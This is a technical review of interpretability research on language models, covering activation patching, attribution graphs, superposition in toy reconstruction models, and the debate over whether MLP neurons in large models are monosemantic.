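Lieberum and colleagues then tried to explain the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. Three dimensions of these heads' queries and keys were enough to preserve their performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "second item". This guess held when the question's formatting changed, but when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to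 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla also did poorly on that version of the task.

Activation patching located important components in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the account of what they compute was only partly right. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not fully explain. One possibility is backup behaviour, in which other components compensate when these are patched.

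Selecting components by direct effect can also make a circuit too large. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared this method with patching on a transformer trained for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. Selection by direct effect consistently produced larger circuits than patching did, with many unnecessary components. The exact sizes depended on an arbitrary threshold, but the comparison suggests that some of Chinchilla's 45 components may also be unnecessary.

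### Circuits across model sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna et al., 2024) examined whether a circuit found in a small language model also exists in larger ones. The study extracted circuits for four simple tasks from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data.

Models with at least 160 million parameters used broadly the same algorithm for indirect object identification. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name. The smallest of these models lacked one type of head that the others used. Circuits tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

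The algorithm was more stable than the attention heads that implemented it. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion training tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task. Heads of the same type can even have opposite effects in different models. Heads that suppress repeated words reduced GPT-2 small's performance on this task but improved Pythia's.

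This is good evidence that a finding can transfer between language models of different sizes. But the models shared a design and training data, and Tigges and colleagues chose tasks easy enough for small models. They warn that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that traces a computation through features instead of whole components. The method replaces a model's MLP neurons with features from a learned dictionary and, for each prompt, fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values the model computed. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms. This largely restores the conditions under which patching the additive regression model gave exact results. An attribution graph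 shows the contributions that matter most.

The dictionary is only an approximation. For an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest dictionary predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Error terms make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but the mechanisms may still differ.

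*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to features for Austin. Suppressing the Texas features in the original model and adding features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

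The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also cannot explain why a model attends where it does. In regression transformers, fixing the attention patterns and normalisation scales would leave out steps that researchers already understand, such as the division in Hagiwara's transformer.

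A newer approach describes activations in words instead of tracing circuits. Munigety summarises work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance, and the method helped with audits of Opus 4.6 before its release. But the descriptions included false claims about the prompt, and further training did not make these less frequent.

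### Number sequences in LLaMA 3.1 8B

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes and patching on a task close to regression. Each prompt listed 29 numbers. The steps between consecutive numbers, mostly from −9 to 9, eventually began to repeat in the same order. To predict the next number, the model had to find the step that came next in the earlier cycle and add it to the last number.

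Over 10,000 sequences, the model had an average error of 4.27 and an R² of 0.9958. This accuracy alone does not show that the model found the pattern, because repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5, and an R² above 0.999 if the numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 999.

The experiments on the model's activations are more informative. After layer 7, linear probes recovered the required step from the token where it first occurred, with an R² above 0.8. For patching, the researchers took 100 sequences that the model had completed exactly and inserted activations from them into an altered prompt consisting only of the number 100. They patched one earlier token at a time, together with the final token's queries, which determine where it attends. From about layer 14, inserting the activations of the token that held the required step made the model more likely to answer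 100 plus that step.

This result supports the claim that the model stores a step and can add it to a new number. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the right token, because the inserted queries already contained that information. It also shows that researchers can combine probing and patching on a numerical task in a language model when they know which intermediate values to look for.

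### Faster estimates and benchmarks

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation between the clean and altered runs by the metric's gradient with respect to that activation. The estimate is exact for the additive model, but for other models it assumes the metric changes linearly with each activation.

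*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared these estimates with real patching. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on a factual task in Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2's indirect object task, the estimates identified 19 of the 20 most important heads. A correction based on second derivatives found all 20 but barely improved the overall rankings. It moved one head, which ranked 7th by real patching, from 27th to 12th.

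Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, also found that gradients predict patch effects in GPT-2-style models when the changes are small. They propose, but have not yet tested, using measurements from a small model to choose where to patch a larger one, which would be a direct form of transfer.

Another variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along the path between the altered and clean inputs, as integrated gradients does. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit discovery, and other gradient-based methods are competitive. These methods still need pairs of clean and altered prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that these pairs are much harder to construct for natural text and multi-step behaviour than for templated tasks.

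Benchmarks usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well the model performs when altered activations replace everything outside the circuit. A high score can be misleading, as in the regression model with a backup. Keeping A and B preserves the full output of 8, while keeping B and C gives 7.4, or 92.5% of it. Both circuits would pass the 80% threshold that Tigges and colleagues required, even though C contributes nothing on the clean input.

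## Superposition in a small reconstruction model

Researchers who probe or patch a single direction usually assume that it carries a single feature. This cannot hold for every feature in superposition, because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, and at most d directions in d dimensions can be orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies this problem in networks small enough to work out the errors by hand.

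### The model and its loss

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to d numbers, h = Wx, and the same matrix expands it again:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned bias. Column w_i of W is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of all the x_i w_i. Before the bias, the output for feature i is the dot product w_i·h. Training minimises the squared error

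Σ_i I_i (x_i − output_i)²,

where the experimenter chooses the importance I_i of each feature.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i·w_j)².

The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second is interference, which grows when directions overlap. In a linear model, interference always outweighs the benefit of representing more than d features. The ReLU removes some of this interference. If only one feature is active, a negative dot product pushes an inactive feature's output below zero, and the ReLU sets it to the correct value of zero.

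### Dropped, dedicated or shared

Suppose the model has two features and one dimension. It can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and r, with r ≤ 1.

If the model drops the less important feature, its best constant guess is p/2, and the expected loss is r(p/3 − p²/4). If the features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, for an expected loss of (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing therefore wins when

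p < 4r/(2 + 5r).

If two features are equally important, having them share a dimension gives a lower loss than dropping one when p, the probability that each feature is active, is below 0.57. If one feature is a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 0.16. Sparsity favours sharing because sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which has probability p², while dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, which has probability p. This comparison leaves out some solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for the model without a bias and found that when both features are dense and important, the model can give them nearly the same direction.

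Larger models show the same three outcomes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. With dense inputs, the two most important features got a dimension each and the rest were left out. At 80% sparsity, the top four formed two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% all five formed a pentagon. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compressed 32 features into eight dimensions at 95% sparsity, with each feature 10% less important than the one before. The model represented the first 22 and dropped the ten least important.

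To measure how much of a dimension a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. This is 1 for a dedicated dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon and 0 for a dropped feature. The values add up to at most d.

Bal's formula uses w_i instead of ŵ_i, so a feature with an almost zero vector can score 1. This would explain the paper's impossible result that all 160 features in a 20-dimensional model had dedicated dimensions when inputs were dense. The paper also describes a possible new regime at 99% sparsity, where every feature scored about 0.08. Multiplying by the reported ‖w_i‖² of 1.40 corrects this to 0.11, which is close to the 0.125 each feature would score if 160 features shared 20 dimensions equally, so this looks like ordinary superposition.

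Bal also found that insufficient training can look like superposition. With 20 features in 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity, about 82% of features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. Because rare features take longer to learn, it was only after 8,000 steps that every feature had its own dimension.

### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.309. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.809. The table shows the hidden vector's dot product with each direction when only feature 1 is active and when features 1 and 3 are both active, with each active feature set to 1. It also shows the model's output with a suitable bias.

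| Feature | Reading, 1 active | Output, 1 active | Reading, 1 and 3 active | Output, 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.447 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the negative readings and a negative bias removes the two readings of 0.309. The bias also lowers the correct answer, but the model can offset this by lengthening its vectors. Lengthening them enough to multiply every dot product by 1.447, then adding a bias of −0.447, leaves 1 unchanged and turns 0.309 into 0. The correction is exact only when the active feature has a value of 1. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.276. Elhage and colleagues found both the longer vectors and the negative bias in their trained pentagons.

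When features 1 and 3 are active, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent. A probe along w₂ with a threshold of 0.5 would detect feature 2, and probes for the two active features would miss them. Cosine similarity would be just as misleading, because h = w₁ + w₃ points exactly along w₂. Deleting that direction would erase everything the model had stored, and a researcher might then attribute the effects of features 1 and 3 to feature 2.

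Reading all five directions together does not solve the problem either, because feature 2 alone, with a value of 0.618, would produce the same h. A decoder could identify the right pair if every feature had to be 0 or 1, but not if intermediate values were possible.

Such collisions are fairly rare when features are sparse. At 95% sparsity, about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly two that are not neighbours. Neighbouring pairs cause less trouble, since both read 1.309 and the other three fall below zero. Rearranging the vectors would not help much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the squared overlaps of n unit vectors in d dimensions add up to at least n(n − d)/d. For five vectors in two dimensions, the pentagon achieves this minimum of 7.5.

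### Interference in wider models

If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along an axis, their dot product is one coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical dot product has size 1/√d. If k features are active with value 1 and their dot products with an absent feature are independent, the variances add up to k/d, so the absent feature's reading has noise of about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude.

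The table applies this to a small model and to one as wide as a large language model. The feature counts are only illustrative.

| | Small model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 20 | 8,192 |
| Active features | 2 | 100 |
| All features | 40 | 10 million |
| Typical overlap of two directions | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| Noise in one reading | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Chance that an absent feature reads above 0.5 | 6% | 3 in a million |
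| Absent features reading above 0.5, per input | 2 | 30 |

The wide model has 50 times as many active features but only about a third of the noise, because it is 410 times wider. Adding inactive features creates more chances for a false alarm without making any single reading noisier. With 10 million features, there are about 30 false alarms per input, even though each one is very unlikely. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 would nearly eliminate them, and the wide model would still miss fewer than one in a thousand of the active features. But this works only for features at full strength, and a feature with a value of 0.3 would usually go undetected.

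Random directions are close to the best possible here, because the bound from Shi and colleagues implies that the average squared overlap cannot be much below 1/d when there are far more features than dimensions.

Correlation is a bigger problem because the noise stays at √(k/d) only if positive and negative overlaps tend to cancel. If 100 features from the same topic are active together and each overlaps an absent feature by +0.011, the readout for the absent feature is 1.1, higher than for a feature that is active on its own.

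### Limits on storage

How many features a layer can store depends on the decoder used to read them. Shi and colleagues analyze two on-or-off features that share one dimension in opposite directions. If each is active 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder recovers both with an R² of 0.95, while the best linear probe reaches only 0.5 however sparse they are. A low linear-probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

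*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares these two kinds of reading when any k or fewer of n features may be active. If the decoder may search for the sparsest input that fits the activations, a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough. If each feature has one fixed linear probe, a width proportional to k² log n is enough, and a width of at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe barely changes this. In both cases, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

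The k² comes from guarding against the worst case. One way to keep the total interference from k features below 0.5 is to keep every overlap below 0.5/k. For k = 100 this limit is 0.005, less than half the typical overlap at width 8,192. So linear probes on the wide model could read most random inputs correctly and still fail badly on deliberately chosen ones. For example, activating the 100 features that overlap most with an absent feature would push that feature's reading to about 5.

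### Limits on computation

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The ordinary method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When inputs were very sparse, the trained network approximated the absolute values of more than 20 features by using each neuron for several of them.

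Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied how a network can detect, for every pair among n features, whether both are active. Using a separate neuron for each pair would take about n²/2 neurons. Their construction needs only about n^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair gives a good estimate for that pair, because the errors from other features are small when inputs are sparse. These errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that correct them.

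They also showed that a feature can be perfectly separable by a linear probe yet useless to the next layer. Separability allows the gap between "present" and "absent" to be arbitrarily small, so the next layer may be unable to combine the feature with another.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument to prove an upper limit on F, the number of pairs a layer can detect. Specifying which F pairs to detect takes on the order of F log F bits. A layer of d neurons has about d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, F can be at most of order d²/log d. At width 8,192, the limit is about 5 million, ignoring constant factors, whereas storage capacity grows exponentially with width. The limit applies to a network design that must be able to detect any chosen list of pairs, so a single special collection of pairs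 can exceed it.

Li and colleagues calculated the width needed for one layer of threshold units to detect every pair of features correctly from random directions. With 100 active features out of 10 million, their formulas give between 22,000 and 33,000 dimensions, depending on how the thresholds are set and what counts as success. Under the same assumptions, reading every feature individually would take about 7,600 dimensions with the best threshold. These approximations become exact only for very large models, but they show that a layer wide enough to store features may be too narrow to compute with them reliably.

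Interference also makes weights harder to interpret. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study weights that appear to connect features only because of superposition. They consider these weights a central obstacle to moving from attribution graphs of single prompts to circuits that describe the model more broadly.

### What the small model assumes

The reconstruction model rests on four assumptions that may fail in a language model:

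- Features are independent. In text, many features occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained models on correlated features, these tended to get orthogonal directions, which reduces interference. When space was short they ended up side by side or merged into one direction, and a method looking for two separate features would then fail.
- The experimenter knows the sparsity. All the calculations above depend on k or p, which are unknown for a language model and probably vary enormously. Elhage and colleagues point out that a person of modest fame may come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.
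- There is one layer, and its job is to reproduce the input. A language model has many layers and is trained to predict the next token, and a feature can help with that even if nothing could recover its exact value.
- Each feature is a straight direction. Shi and colleagues cite language-model features that follow curves or span several dimensions, and the wave-like representations of numbers that Kadlčík and colleagues found are another exception. A network could even pack two numbers into one by storing a rounded version of the first in the leading digits and the second in the rest. Elhage and colleagues doubt that this is common, because the model would have to unpack the numbers before using them.

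Elhage and colleagues expected larger networks to show superposition too, with some neurons responding to one feature and others to several. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other regular shapes, which they suspected were partly a quirk of the toy model.

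## Superposition and size in language models

A language model could use superposition in two places, the residual stream and the MLP layers. In the residual stream, features are directions and the architecture favours no particular axes. In the MLP layers, each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which favours, to some extent, aligning features with single neurons. The reconstruction model has one narrow layer, so it cannot show which of these places has superposition in a large model. Many researchers assumed that both did, until several studies in late 2025 and 2026 challenged the assumption about neurons.

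### Polysemantic neurons and learned dictionaries

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to explain. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) recounts that in 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

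Superposition would explain these results, because a layer with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature in the direction (1, 1) and another in the direction (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are orthogonal. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. They call superposition in language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

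Ambiguous words can also make neurons appear to encode more features than they do. A neuron that fires for both "financial bank" and "river bank" may encode only the word "bank", before the model distinguishes the two senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared between two senses of a word encoded only the word itself, so standard metrics overestimate superposition.

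Learned dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders, provide the other main evidence. Their features are often easier to describe than neurons, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. But researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. In 2023, Anthropic researchers writing in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread split MLP activations into more features than there were neurons because they already believed the layer was probably in superposition. The number of features therefore cannot confirm that belief. Barez and colleagues add that these methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

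Some of those features may be single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 public transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate an MLP layer, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, nearly half of the active features each tracked a single neuron. Only these features reappeared when training started from a different random seed, and the weights of the others stayed close to their starting values. The others are weak evidence for superposition, though they could still be real features that transcoders find unreliably.

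### Overlapping vectors and scaling laws

A different argument starts from neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) modified the reconstruction model so that some features were more common than others, then used weight decay to control how much superposition the model learned.

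With weak superposition, the model represents its most frequent features and ignores the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the model has room for m features, that total is roughly

∫ i^(−α) di from m to infinity = m^(1−α)/(α − 1).

With strong superposition, the model represents every feature and the loss comes from interference. Squared overlaps between directions shrink in proportion to 1/m, and so does the loss unless a few features are far more common than the others. For α = 1.2, doubling the width would cut the loss by 13% with weak superposition and by half with strong superposition.

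Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as that feature's direction. The average squared overlap between directions was roughly proportional to 1/width. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on size, the remaining loss fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied an exponent of −0.88.

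The overlap result shows only that token vectors are spread out about as well as random ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens cannot fit into 4,096 dimensions without overlaps. The lowest possible average squared overlap is 0.000224, and random directions would give 0.000244. The measurement did not involve neurons, and any claim that the model packs abstract concepts in the same way is an inference. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the original analysis of overlaps describes one bottleneck, not a deep model's whole computation.

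The loss exponent is better evidence for the theory, but wider models in these families also had more layers. Liu and colleagues do not know how much of the improvement in loss came from depth. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, so their result may not extend to the largest models.

### Cammarata's rereading of the classic examples

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that researchers, including himself, had misread the classic evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to read. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit that fits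 the description.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes remained interpretable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas the superposition account would predict neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

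The reconstruction model could not have merged independent features, because they shared no broader category. When Elhage and colleagues trained their model on correlated features, some did merge. Real images and text contain many related features, so the small model's assumption of independence may have made packing look more natural than it is.

A neuron in a modern MLP multiplies two numbers, one of them a gate that mostly switches the neuron on or off, so its activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

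He argues that many responses that seem unrelated grow out of each other during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains why the responses share a neuron, but it also shows how much the 90% depends on judgement, since someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two separate functions.

The figure also depends on the cut-off for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and warns against treating the figure as precise. The rise from 1.7% to 90% can't measure how much networks have changed, because the tools and criteria changed too.

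### Sparse neurons in Qwen3.6 and Llama

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

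This shows that a researcher can ignore most neurons on any one token with little loss, but not that each neuron has one meaning, because superposition also works best when activity is sparse. A neuron that responds to 50 unrelated features, each of which appears once in 100,000 tokens, would still be inactive on 99.95% of tokens.

Other experiments in the paper examined more directly what individual neurons mean. For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Using descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents, a judge model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing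 a neuron.

Random text is an easy comparison, because a passage about Colorado is harder to tell apart from one about Utah than from an arbitrary passage. The 73% figure applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range, which supports their focus on strong activations. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

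Dense language models, which use every MLP neuron on every token, also have sparse neuron circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping only about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two) preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them destroyed it. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

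Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they used the MLP's output, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Circuits made from the output's coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made from the neurons.

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's test in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons and sorted 23 with especially clear descriptions into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. The test shows that some neurons have clear roles, but it left the other 234 unexplained. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

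### What a neuron adds

Most of this research is about what makes a neuron fire. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a lens to interpret those vectors.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron added "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activated the neuron did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that, across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

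This figure could hold even if many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, so it cannot confirm Cammarata's 90%. It also depends on the lens, which could miss a second concept that it translates poorly. Still, it partly addresses the older objection to neurons, because a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs can have a simple effect.

### Neurons needed per token

Goodfire measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many of the strongest activations had to be kept per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

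In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
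| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These counts cover all layers, so part of the increase comes from added depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number needed per layer rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

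The method may also exaggerate the trend. A 2.9% limit on the increase in loss is stricter for a better model, because it allows an increase of 0.087 if the original loss is 3 but only 0.058 if it is 2. And the strongest activations are not always the ones that affect the output most, so fewer neurons might be enough if they were chosen in a better way.

The post's title claims more than this result shows. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a single function, making the model clean in Cammarata's sense, a full explanation of a single token would still be far too long to read. Sparsity shortens explanations relative to model size, but they still get longer as models grow.

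### Routing, thresholds and test texts

Mixture-of-experts models raise another difficulty. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seem unusually selective, activating most strongly on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. A neuron that responds to any capitalised word will look like a detector of place names if its expert receives only text about geography.

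To test how much the router contributed, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's sorting. The narrow description may still be right in practice, because an expert's neurons run only on tokens routed to that expert, but it is poor evidence about dense models. The group has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on token identity, so the effect there could be smaller.

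Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of neurons, but that figure also excludes an expert that runs on every token, which they did not prune. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss budget. The result is still sparse, but less strikingly.

Any such measurement depends on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. These tests matter because interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected. A second function that rarely appears in ordinary text would hardly affect the average loss or a sample of strong activations. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a Colorado neuron with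 a rare mode for tornadoes. In-context regression would be a good addition to these tests because the prompts are unusual and the experimenter can calculate the right answers.

Cammarata's 90% figure has to be tested differently, by having people or models label neurons under rules fixed in advance. inneratom-ai has announced such a study.

### Compression in the residual stream

The two sides may be describing different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the residual stream compresses features roughly as the small model does, but the MLP neurons do not. Her claim applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

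Comparing neuron counts with the size of the residual stream supports her view. Gemma 3 27B has 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. By inneratom-ai's counts, 53 neurons are needed per dimension of the stream on one token, compared with 22 in the smallest Gemma 3 model. With more neurons than dimensions, the neurons' output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has a single meaning. Some of these neurons probably write the same concept, so there are fewer distinct features than neurons, but the comparison suggests that the stream gets more crowded as models grow.

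Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. Hänni and colleagues showed by construction that networks can include layers for such corrections, but this does not show that training produces these layers or that the corrections are worthwhile. Linsefors's remaining evidence is that weight decomposition found fewer active MLP components than neurons in one language model.

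One objection is that language models know more facts than they have neurons. The blog post *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP that stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. A neuron in Gemma 3 27B has about 16,000 weights. Choosing the right answer from a million candidates takes 20 bits, so if each weight held two bits, a neuron would have room for about 1,600 facts.

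Each neuron would then have to help recall many facts, but it would not need many unrelated meanings. For example, a neuron for Texas can help recall facts about Dallas, Austin and Houston. Shone and Dunlap found something like this in trained models. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### Consequences for methods built on the small model

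If the residual stream is packed, the reconstruction model remains a useful test for probes, patching along single directions and dictionaries fitted to the stream. Interference also affects attempts to read connections between neurons from the weights, even if the neurons are clean. The direct connection between two neurons depends on the overlap between the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads. In the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, unrelated vectors of length 1 typically overlap by 0.014. A neuron near the end of the model has more than a million others before it, and the largest accidental overlap among that many would be about 0.07.

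Anthropic researchers had seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that never fired together across millions of tokens. They suspected these connections were interference but had no further evidence. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson therefore trained a one-layer transformer in which they could score each weight by how strongly it affected the output and whether that effect helped.

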